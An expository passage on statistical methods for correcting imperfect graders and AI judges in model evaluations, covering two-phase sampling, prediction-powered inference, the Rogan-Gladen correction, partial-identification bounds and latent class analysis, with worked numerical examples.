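When a group has no tasks, new ones have to be written. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) tried to have language models write them. They began with 2,058 core tasks from 123 occupations in business and finance, computing and management. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the tools and materials that an exam on each task would need. The researchers kept tasks that needed only text and data, could be done remotely, and seemed feasible to test with a practical exam.

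Only 149 tasks, or 7.2%, remained. Most of the others dropped out because they needed images or software tools, so the 7.2% isn't an estimate of how much work is checkable. Agents now have many of these tools, so a new attempt could cover far more.

For each remaining task, a model wrote an exam with instructions, invented materials such as a company's accounts, an answer key, and a script to score the submissions. Of the exams Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, 83% passed the automatic checks, compared with only 16% of those OpenAI's o3 wrote. On the valid exams, models from 2024 averaged 40.5% and those from 2025 averaged 66.5%. No human experts validated the exams, and no people took them for comparison.

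This approach fills gaps in occupational coverage, but it can still leave out tasks that are hard to check. Every exam must have an answer key and a scoring script, and the prompt specifies materials with "predictable outcomes", so a task without a predictable outcome must be left out or changed into a different task.

Some of the results suggest that this happened. Models averaged 80%, one of their highest scores, on monitoring and evaluating financial staff and recommending promotions and dismissals. In a real firm, that work depends on months of observation and knowing the people involved, and a bad decision may take a year to show. An exam that a script can mark is more likely to test whether the model applies stated criteria to a written record. Models averaged 98% on helping to develop an annual budget, but only 13% on calculating an online shop's revenue and expenses.

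If an evaluator used such exams to represent management, weighting management by its proper share of the work could raise the score for the wrong reason. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler suggest using a language model to judge answers that aren't numerical. This would allow more open-ended tasks but introduce the judge's errors, such as favouring AI output over better human work.

An evaluator could test for this distortion by having people rate how easy the original job tasks and the exams made from them are to check, without telling them which exam belongs to which task. If the exams are consistently easier to check than the tasks, they belong in the group of checkable tasks, whatever occupation they came from, and the hard-to-check group is still empty.

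## Estimating the error from a sample of expert reviews

Reweighting changes how much each task counts but leaves the grader's verdicts unchanged. Correcting those verdicts requires experts, who can rarely review more than a small share of the work. Survey statisticians have long combined a few careful judgements with many cheap ones, and AI evaluators have recently adopted the same methods.

### Two-phase sampling

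In two-phase sampling, researchers make a cheap measurement of every case and an expensive one of a random few. On a benchmark, the automatic grader scores every attempt and experts review a random subsample. Each reviewed attempt then has both a score and an expert verdict, and the average difference between them shows how far off the grader is. The evaluator adds that difference to the overall score:

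corrected success = average score over all *N* attempts + average of (expert verdict − score) over the *n* reviewed attempts

Scores and verdicts are 1 for acceptable work and 0 otherwise. The last term estimates the negative of the grading error.

Suppose the grader passes 80% of 1,000 attempts and experts review 100 of them at random. They reject 25 that the grader passed and accept 5 that it failed. The experts' pass rate on the sample is therefore 20 points lower than the grader's, so the corrected success rate is 60%.

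Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces this formula to survey statisticians of the 1970s and gives its variance:

variance = (1 − *n*/*N*) × *S*² / *n*

*S*² is the variance of the differences between verdict and score. The first factor shrinks to zero as experts get closer to reviewing every attempt. In the example, *S*² is 0.26, which gives a standard error of 4.8 points. If the reviewed attempts are a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, although a bad grader makes it less precise.

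### How many reviews a cheap score saves

The grader in this example is so poor that the evaluator would do slightly better to ignore it. The 100 expert verdicts alone also give 60%, with a standard error of 4.6 points. To avoid such a loss, the evaluator can give the grader less weight:

corrected success = average verdict in the sample + *λ* × (average score over all attempts − average score in the sample)

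Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best value is the covariance of scores and verdicts divided by the variance of the scores, which is 0.44 here. With that value, and far more attempts than reviews, the saving depends only on *ρ*, the correlation between scores and verdicts:

reviews needed with the grader / reviews needed without it = 1 − *ρ*²

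The table shows how many reviews a standard error of 5 points takes when true success is 60%.

| Correlation between scores and verdicts | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96 |
| 0.36 (the grader in the example) | 84 |
| 0.7 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 18 |

A grader with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would reach a correlation of 0.9. The saving grows slowly at first as the correlation rises, so a mediocre grader saves little.

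Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this correlation sets the limit for any unbiased correction. They studied AI judges, which are language models that mark other models' work. A judge that is no more accurate than the model it marks can at best halve the number of expert reviews needed. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit applies to the newest models, which are the ones evaluators mostly want to test. A judge might save more reviews if marking the work is much easier than doing it, for instance with a detailed expert rubric, but that is least likely on hard-to-check tasks.

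Developers of AI judges often report how frequently the judge agrees with people, but this is a poor guide to its value. If 90% of a model's work is acceptable, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time and saves no reviews. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 90% agreement can put a score up to 10 points too high or too low. Such a judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if they differ by more than 20 points.

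### The correction worked on METR's data

METR's study of software maintainers was close to a two-phase design because maintainers reviewed every patch that passed the tests and a few that failed. In the main results, METR counted every failing patch as unacceptable. The Begg and Greenes correction instead multiplies the acceptance rate for each test result by the number of attempts with that result.

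If each of the five models attempted all 95 issues, there were 475 attempts.

| | Passed the tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 265 | about 210 |
| Attempts that maintainers reviewed | 265 | 31, covering 27 issues |
| Acceptable work among these | about 108 | on 1 issue |
| Estimated acceptable work among all attempts | about 108 | about 8 |

The 108 comes from the overall acceptance rate of about 23%. The 8 is 210 × 1/27, which treats the rate per issue as a rate per patch. Eight more acceptable patches in 475 raise the acceptance rate by 1.6 points.

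That figure is very uncertain. With one success in 27, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.1% to 19%, so the correction could add anywhere from almost nothing to about 8 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the failures that nobody reviewed. Maintainers saw all the passes, so the passes add no sampling error for these attempts.

METR's main finding still holds after the correction. The gap between the tests and the maintainers was 24.2 points after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness. Adding 1.6 points to the raw acceptance rate reduces the adjusted gap to about 22 points, and adding 8 reduces it to about 12. However, the interval assumes a random sample, and METR took the 31 patches from a pilot and a later check. If those patches were unusually bad, the true correction could be larger than 8 points.

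Reviewing more failures and fewer passes would have made METR's estimate of the acceptance rate modestly more precise. Mozer recommends Neyman's 1934 allocation rule, which makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its errors. Under this rule, METR's 296 reviews would have covered about 227 passes and 69 failures instead of 265 and 31. If the reviews were chosen at random in both cases, this would lower the standard error from about 1.4 percentage points to 1.1. Choosing the failures at random would have mattered more than changing the split.

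Medicine has similar cases, in which a large group has a low rate of positives. Laboratories can test breast tumours for a protein called HER-2 with a cheap stain, and specialised laboratories can then confirm the result with a more expensive genetic test. de Groot, Dendukuri and colleagues (2012), in *Adjusting for Partial Verification or Workup Bias in Meta-Analyses*, estimate that 77% of tumours have the lowest staining scores and that only 3% of these are positive on the genetic test. This group is so large that it still contains about one in seven of all positive tumours, which researchers would miss if they verified only the high scores.

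An audit of passes alone can miss a benchmark's errors in the same way. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes coding benchmarks that Meta built from its own software, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. Three engineers checked 58 verdicts from a random 5% of the tasks and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed the agent for leaving out details that the task never mentioned.

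With these figures, the two-phase correction would raise the pass rate by 5/58, or about 9 points. Most of the arguable verdicts involved the same fault. If the work in all 13 arguable cases was also good and the grader had wrongly failed it, the correction would be 31 points. The experts' uncertainty therefore matters more here than the small sample size.

### Multiple imputation

Begg and Greenes' method needs a separate rate for every group, which becomes impractical when many features affect the verdict. Multiple imputation handles this by predicting the missing verdicts. An analyst fits a model to the reviewed attempts, using features such as which tests a patch failed and how long it is. The model gives each unreviewed attempt a probability of being acceptable, and a random draw with that probability fills in the verdict. The analyst repeats the whole process *m* times, averages the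 *m* success rates and combines their uncertainty:

total variance = average variance within each completed dataset + (1 + 1/*m*) × variance between the *m* results

The second part measures how much the result depends on the guesses, and it is large when the reviews provide little information about the missing verdicts.

Harel and Zhou, who proposed this method for partly verified medical studies, claimed that it was more accurate than the Begg and Greenes correction even in simple cases. They reported that the correction underestimated sensitivity and overestimated specificity even when verification was random among patients with the same test result. de Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008) repeated the comparison in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited* and found that both methods gave similar results; a computational error had caused the difference Harel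 and Zhou reported.

Multiple imputation is therefore more convenient when there are many features, and Arifin and Yusof note that most statistical software includes it. It can't make up for missing reviews, though. With valid work on only one of METR's 27 issues, an imputation model would have almost no data for predicting which failing patches maintainers would accept.

### The Rogan and Gladen correction

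An evaluator who already knows how often a judge makes mistakes can correct its scores without reviewing any new work. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Applied to an AI judge, it becomes:

true success = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity gives a score of 34% to a model that succeeds on 20% of tasks. The formula recovers the true success rate: (0.34 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.2.

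The denominator also magnifies errors. For a judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a five-point error in the estimate. For a judge that guesses, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to AI judges and derived confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both for the method to beat having people review the same number of attempts directly. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough, though the best, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a much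 smaller judge was good enough.

The correction works well with an accurate judge and enough examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, using a language model to decide whether two reviewers made similar points. In a hand-labelled sample, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it called 10% of the pairs in a new set similar, the corrected figure would be about 8%. The study applied the error rates from the hand-labelled sample to 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the rates were the same throughout.

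With poor judges or few examples, the results can be impossible:

- In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), an evaluation of AI judges, 30 of 35 corrected scores exceeded 100%.
- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three examples from which to estimate a judge's specificity on film recommendations, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.
- *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. The judge flagged no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23, so the formula gave a defect rate of zero or less.

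A result below 0% or above 100% means that the error rates are wrong for this work or too uncertain to use. Cutting the result off at 0% or 100% hides this problem.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which machine-learning researchers introduced in 2023, corrects a large set of AI predictions with a small set of human labels. Mozer shows that for an average, such as a success rate, PPI is identical to the two-phase formula. A later version, PPI++, adds an adjustable weight and is identical to the formula with *λ*, which survey statisticians also had decades earlier.

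The main change for evaluators is that they can use an AI judge instead of the automatic grader to produce the inexpensive scores. The method then also works on tasks with no answer key, if experts can judge a random sample.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan and Gladen correction. The table compares the two methods on the model that succeeds on 20% of tasks, with the same judge, 100 random expert reviews and a very large number of judged attempts.

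| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen | 5.5 points |
| Expert reviews alone | 4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 1 | 4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best *λ* | 3.2 points |

The best version needs about a third fewer expert reviews. The Rogan and Gladen correction is worse here than ignoring the judge, so its only advantage is that an evaluator might reuse the judge's error rates for another model.

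Several groups have developed these methods for AI evaluation. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) combines AI labels with human ones to evaluate models without bias. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out how to balance a cheap, often inaccurate rater against an expensive one. *Efficient model performance evaluation using a combination of expert and crowd-sourced labels* reports a 42% lower labelling cost for one model at a large technology company, with the same precision as expert labels alone.

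Evaluators can lose the guarantee of an unbiased result without noticing. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. An evaluator who sends extra cases to experts because the first few looked odd needs a method designed for adaptive sampling. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) deals with training a predictor on the same labels that later correct it. A judge tuned on the reviewed attempts will look more accurate on them than on the rest, so the correction will be too small unless separate reviews are used for tuning.

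### Disagreement among experts

All these methods treat the expert's verdict as correct, but another reviewer would often have given a different one. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR, for example, rejected some human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

Random mistakes in yes-or-no verdicts don't cancel out. If experts reverse 10% of their verdicts by accident, a model that succeeds on 20% of tasks appears to succeed on 26%, because they have more failed attempts to accept by mistake than successful ones to reject. Collecting more reviews of the same kind would only make the estimate of that 26% more precise. Having two experts independently review some of the attempts shows how often they disagree, though not which of them is right.

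Experts may also agree with the grader too readily. Meta's engineers saw the grader's reasoning before they rated its verdicts, and METR told maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. Reviewers who know this may check less carefully for bugs. If so, the correction would be too small.

### Judges that err more on some tasks

AI judges may overrate AI output, as Hong found. If an AI judge overrates all the work in an evaluation equally, the two-phase correction removes this bias along with every other average error. It doesn't remove the bias from comparisons between groups that the judge overrates by different amounts.

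This matters for the coverage error, which depends on the difference between success rates on checkable and hard-to-check tasks. In the invented example below, half of the reviews come from each kind of task, and the evaluator applies the same correction to both.

| | Checkable tasks | Hard-to-check tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| AI judge's score | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
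| After subtracting the average error of 15 points | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The average over both kinds of task is now correct, but the estimated difference between them is still only half its true size. Mozer shows that adding more reviews never removes this bias. Removing it requires estimating a separate correction for each kind of task, with enough expert reviews of the hard-to-check tasks to do so.

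Judges' errors do vary this much in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Google's Gemma 4 31B to judge another model's answers to exam questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random, was 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology. Both subjects had answer keys, so the study doesn't show how well judges do on hard-to-check work, but error rates measured in one subject would clearly have been wrong for the other.

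Some evaluators instead try to remove the effect of a judge's known preferences, such as a liking for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helps only when the reference ranking doesn't share the preference. On a dataset with seven answers to each question, the method found 58% of the top two answers before the effect of length was removed and 52% after, because longer answers did rank higher. An evaluator needs expert reviews to know whether the reference ranking shares the judge's preference.

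### Error rates that go out of date

Reusing old reviews for a new model would save the most expert time, but it is risky. Suppose experts reviewed a model that succeeded on 60% of tasks and found that the judge had 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The judge gave the model a score of 62%, so the two-phase correction was −2 points. The next model succeeds on 80% of tasks.

| Estimate for the new model | Judge's error rates stay the same | Specificity falls to 60% |
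|---|---|---|
| AI judge's score | 76% | 80% |
| With the old two-phase correction | 74% | 78% |
| With the old rates in the Rogan and Gladen formula | 80% | 86% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan and Gladen formula because it allows for a change in the model's success rate, as the first column shows. But it requires stable error rates, and these may change if a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. In the second column, the raw score is correct by chance, and both corrections make it less accurate.

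Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges stay accurate as the models they judge improve (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*). They trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to competition mathematics problems, then had them judge answers from newer, stronger models. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across all nine combinations of judge and training method. Training on the newer answers raised accuracy in every case.

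Even moderate changes can reverse a comparison. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's.

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen 2.5 | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
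| Rogan and Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate reviews for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared error rates, the correction put the wrong model ahead by a wide margin, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead by a factor of roughly three. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, evaluators should weaken their claims instead of looking for a better formula.

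Changing the judge causes a similar problem. On other benchmarks that Meta built, Shahidi and colleagues found that a judge from a different company ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. Mozer warns that AI companies often update their models without notice, so an evaluator may change judges without knowing it.

Fresh reviews of each new model avoid these problems as long as the original experts are available. *EuroExec* (2026), which had people judge AI advice on executive decisions, expects that adding newer models will become less feasible as its organisers lose access to the original experts. New experts would produce different numbers, and the evaluator would have to separate the effect of changing experts from a change in the models.

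Checking whether the old error rates still hold for a new model can take enough expert reviews to measure its success rate directly. Detecting a fall in specificity from 80% to 60% takes about 50 bad attempts from each model. If the new model succeeds on 80% of tasks, experts would have to review about 250 random attempts to find 50 bad ones. Those 250 reviews would measure its success rate to within about 5 points without using the old error rates.

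## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when no correct answer can be established

Sometimes an evaluator can't get even a small sample of usable expert reviews, because the experts are unavailable, disagree, or would have to wait years for the outcome. The evaluator can still calculate the range of success rates possible given the existing results, and how much each further assumption narrows it.

### Worst-case bounds

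Economists call this approach partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains it with missing data. If some people don't answer a yes-or-no survey question, their answers could all be yes or all be no. The range of possible values for the share of the whole population that would answer yes is therefore as wide as the share of people who didn't answer.

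Hard-to-check tasks without a verdict are missing data of this kind. In the formula for true success, *T* = *cK* + (1 − *c*)*H*, the unknown *H* can be anything from 0 to 100%, so:

*cK* ≤ *T* ≤ *cK* + (1 − *c*)

If 30% of the work is checkable and the model succeeds on 60% of that part by the expert standard, checkable tasks contribute 18 points to overall success. The other 70% of the work could add anywhere from 0 to 70 points, so overall success lies between 18% and 88%. Adding checkable tasks to the benchmark would make the 60% estimate more precise but leave the range about 70 points wide.

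The range is valid only if its inputs are accurate. An evaluator who used a lenient grader's 80% in place of the 60% would get a range of 24% to 94% and wrongly rule out success rates between 18% and 24%. If the checkable share could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, and success on it anywhere from 55% to 65%, the range widens to 11% to 93%.

Disputed verdicts can be handled the same way. Suppose reviewers unanimously accept the model's work on 35% of the hard-to-check tasks, unanimously reject it on 25%, and disagree about the remaining 40%. *H* is then between 35% and 75%, and overall success is between 42.5% and 70.5%. Tasks with pending outcomes can be counted like the disputed ones.

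### Assumptions that narrow the range

An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming something about *q*, the success rate on hard-to-check tasks divided by the rate on checkable ones:

*T* = *K* × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*]

| Assumption about hard-to-check tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 18% to 88% |
| The model does no better than on checkable tasks (*q* is at most 1) | 18% to 60% |
| The model does 0.5 to 0.9 times as well | 39% to 56% |
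| The model does exactly as well (*q* = 1) | 60% |

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Anyone who applies a benchmark score to all work is making the strongest assumption, shown in the last row. Statisticians call the equivalent assumption about survey answers "missing at random". Manski considers it rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments.

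The assumption in the second row has some support from Epoch AI's tests on its own work, and from the fact that checkable tasks are easier to train on. But it could fail in a particular workplace. OpenAI's agents did badly at writing inference and serving code, so a team whose checkable work is mostly of that kind might get better results from AI on its reports and plans than on its code. Evidence from work similar to the team's would be more convincing than a general trend.

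Nobody appears to have measured the ratio in the third row directly, so the range of 0.5 to 0.9 is only an illustration. Existing results hardly constrain the ratio. If Claude Fable 5.2 succeeds on 90% of checkable tasks, its results on Epoch AI's work imply a ratio of 0.91 by rubric score and zero by success rate.

An earlier study in which experts judged both kinds of task by the same standard could support a narrower range, but it would have to be fairly large. If experts accepted 24 of 40 checkable results and 16 of 40 hard-to-check ones, the ratio would be 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.05. The ratio may also change between models. In the invented example of two rounds of training, it fell from 0.75 to 0.63 and then rose to 0.84.

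Often the practical question is whether success exceeds some threshold *t*. The ratio at which it does so is the tipping point:

tipping point = (*t*/*K* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

For a threshold of 50%, the break-even ratio is (0.5/0.6 − 0.3) / 0.7, or about 0.76. Overall success is below 50% if the ratio is lower, meaning success on fewer than about 46% of hard-to-check tasks. People who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree on whether it is above or below 0.76.

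Combining several sources can also narrow the range. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put their patients' survival rates at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. Similarly, suppose three offices of a firm do the same mix of work with the same model but differ in how much of it they can check:

| | Share checked | Success on that share | Possible overall success |
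|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 30% | 60% | 18% to 88% |
| Second office | 60% | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| Third office | 50% | 90% | 45% to 95% |

If overall success is the same everywhere, it lies between 45% and 70%. If the three ranges had not overlapped, overall success could not have been the same everywhere.

### Quantitative bias analysis

Epidemiologists often know that a study is biased but not by how much. In quantitative bias analysis, they choose a probability distribution, called a prior, for the size of the bias. They then draw thousands of values from it and correct the study's result with each one, which gives a distribution of corrected results.

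Suppose an evaluator considers every ratio from 0.5 to 0.9 equally likely. The median for overall success is then 47%, and the probability that it is at least 50% is 35%, because 35% of that range lies above the tipping point. If the 60% has a standard error of 5 points, the evaluator draws both that figure and the ratio at random, and 95% of the results fall between about 36% and 60%.

These probabilities depend heavily on the prior. A second analyst who considers every ratio from 0.7 to 1.1 equally likely would put the probability of at least 50% success at 85%. Results on checkable tasks can't show which prior is right, so both analysts should publish theirs to let readers see why they disagree.

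### When review depends on the unknown outcome

Sometimes experts have reviewed a non-random part of the hard-to-check work. Staff may send in results that look suspicious, or ones they are proud of. The chance of review then depends on whether the work is good, which is unknown for unreviewed work.

Zhou extended the Begg and Greenes correction to this situation in 1993. The method requires a ratio *k*, the chance that a sick patient has the diagnosis verified divided by the chance that a healthy patient with the same test result does. Since *k* is usually unknown, Arifin and Yusof explain, researchers try a range of values and report the lowest and highest accuracy that result. For reviewed work, the calculation is:

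share of all work that is good = accepted / (accepted + *k* × rejected)

Suppose staff send 100 of 700 hard-to-check results for review, and experts accept 40. If good and bad work are equally likely to be sent, *k* is 1 and *H* is 40%. If bad work is twice as likely to be sent, *k* is 0.5 and *H* is 57%. If good work is twice as likely to be sent, *k* is 2 and *H* is 25%. With the same checkable tasks as before, overall success is between 35.5% and 58% for *k* between 0.5 and 2.

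In the invented cancer screening programme, the corrected sensitivity rises from 57% to 86% if, among patients with a normal scan, doctors were five times as likely to order a biopsy for those with cancer as for those without. That is close to the 87% calculated from the doctors' notes about lumps.

Kosinski and Barnhart instead considered every possible split of the unverified patients into sick and healthy. Alonzo applies their method to the 487 patients who had a stress echocardiogram, most of whom never had their diagnosis verified, and finds that the scan's sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. Despite this wide range, the method rules out the uncorrected result, a sensitivity of 74% with a specificity of 65%, because any split that gives a sensitivity of 74% also gives a specificity of at least 91%.

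Researchers can also model which patients get verified. Kosinski and Barnhart use three linked regressions to predict who has the disease, what the test result is, and who gets verified, with disease status as a predictor in the third. A computer fills in each missing diagnosis with a probability, refits the regressions, and repeats until the estimates settle. This gives a single answer, but it depends on the regressions having the right form, which the data can't fully confirm because some diagnoses are missing.

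Bayesian versions put priors on the unknown quantities, including Zhou's ratios. Arifin and Yusof describe one for studies that verified nobody with a negative result. An evaluator with no expert verdicts on hard-to-check work is in much the same position, and in both cases the answer depends heavily on the prior.

### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis estimates how accurate several imperfect tests are from how often they agree, without needing any correct answers. Suppose two judges are as accurate as each other, on both good and bad work, and make their mistakes independently. If each is right 80% of the time, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. An analyst who observes 68% agreement can therefore work back to 80% accuracy, provided the judges do better than chance.

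The usual model allows judges to differ in accuracy. With three judges, it has seven unknowns: the share of good work, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent figures, just enough to solve for the unknowns. With two judges, there are five unknowns and only three independent figures, which is too few.

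The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent once we know whether the work is good. If that is false, the estimators "clearly have no basis", according to Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*. Here is an invented example with 100 pieces of work and three AI judges:

| Kind of work | Number | Chance that each judge passes it |
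|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 90% |
| Polished but seriously flawed | 20 | 90% |
| Obviously bad | 40 | 10% |

Only 40 pieces are good, but the judges cannot tell the polished, flawed work from good work. Their verdicts are exactly what three independent judges would produce if 60 pieces were good and each judge had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so latent class analysis gives those figures. The judges' actual specificity is 63%, because each passes 22 of the 60 bad pieces (18 polished and 4 obviously flawed). The analysis has measured how much work looks good to the judges. Because the model fits the verdicts perfectly, a test of fit would not detect the error, and adding judges with the same weakness would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

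Real studies show similar errors. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) cites data on 666 people who had three hearing tests and a reliable diagnosis. Latent class analysis put the first test's false positive rate at 12.9%, but the diagnoses showed it was 40.1%. The analysis also estimated that 54% of the people had impaired hearing, when 42% did.

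In another of Spencer's examples, 954 graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a D or F. The analysis estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of those who had, but university records showed that it missed 26.2%. People who hid or forgot a bad grade probably answered all three questions the same way, which made their answers look accurate. Spencer shows that under fairly general conditions the method's estimates of error rates are too low.

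### Shared errors among AI judges

AI judges have similar training and often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, while independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

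The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard survey formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Kohli also tried weighting judges by accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, an early form of latent class analysis. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

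More accurate judges may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with a known better one. Each model chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models didn't help much, since errors were about as correlated between companies as among Google's own models. The leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open models (0.07). Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

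Asking one model the same question repeatedly has the same problem. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that a standard latent class model underestimated the judge's total error in all 42 settings they tried. They proposed a version that allows for correlation between repeated answers. On a balanced dataset, its 95% intervals for two key quantities contained the true value about 90% of the time. Such a model helps with errors that vary between repetitions, but it can't reveal a flaw that the judge misses every time.

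Without correct answers, it is hard to choose a model of how judges' errors are related. According to the NIH, Dodd and Albert showed that estimates depend on this choice but that data can rarely show which model is right. They also found that the choice matters much less when even a small share of cases has a reliable diagnosis. A few expert verdicts may therefore help more than many additional AI judges.

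### Bounds from judges of known minimum accuracy

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that AI judges' votes alone are consistent with any true rate of good work from 0 to 100%. Judges who voted without regard to quality could have produced any set of votes. Assuming that good work gets at least as many favourable votes as bad work doesn't narrow this range, because both could still get equally many.

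The range narrows once earlier expert reviews have established a minimum sensitivity *a* and a minimum specificity *b* for a judge:

(pass rate + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ true rate ≤ pass rate / *a*

Suppose a judge passes 55% of the hard-to-check work, with a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 70%. *H* is then between 36% and 69%, and overall success in the main example is between 43% and 66%. These bounds don't require judges to make independent errors, and unlike the Rogan and Gladen correction, they don't require exact error rates. But the minimum sensitivity and specificity must still hold for the new model's work.

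Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on 1,000 online responses, of which experts had judged 65% toxic. Using verdicts from three older AI judges, the bounds put the toxic share between 50% and 71%. When the analysis used only the number of judges who flagged each response, the range widened to 35% to 73%, because the analysis could no longer give the most accurate judge more weight. Evaluators should therefore record each judge's verdicts separately.

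### Whether such ranges are too wide to use

Many researchers consider bounds like these impractical. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but later decided the resulting errors were too large to be useful. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), Manski recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman objecting in 1988 that clients need a single number.

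Manski replies that a precise figure based on an assumption nobody can defend gives false confidence, and that people who don't see the uncertainty won't see why better data would be valuable. In the main example, an evaluator who reports 60% has assumed a ratio of 1, while one who reports 46% has assumed 0.67. Without those ratios, a reader can't tell why the two figures differ or what evidence would settle the matter. The range of 39% to 56% is less precise, but a reader who doubts the assumption behind it can substitute another.

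Even the widest range is sometimes enough to make a decision. A company that needs a 90% success rate before it lets an agent work unsupervised can reject this model without making any assumptions, because its success rate can't exceed 88%.

When the threshold falls inside the range, Manski suggests minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose an agent is worth using only above 50% success, and the gain or loss is proportional to the distance from 50%. With a range of 39% to 56%, the company could lose up to 11 points by using the agent and 6 by rejecting it, so it should reject the agent. With a range of 18% to 88%, it could lose up to 32 points by using the agent and 38 by rejecting it, so it should use the agent. The rule always produces a decision, but with very wide bounds the decision may depend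 on extremes that nobody considers likely.

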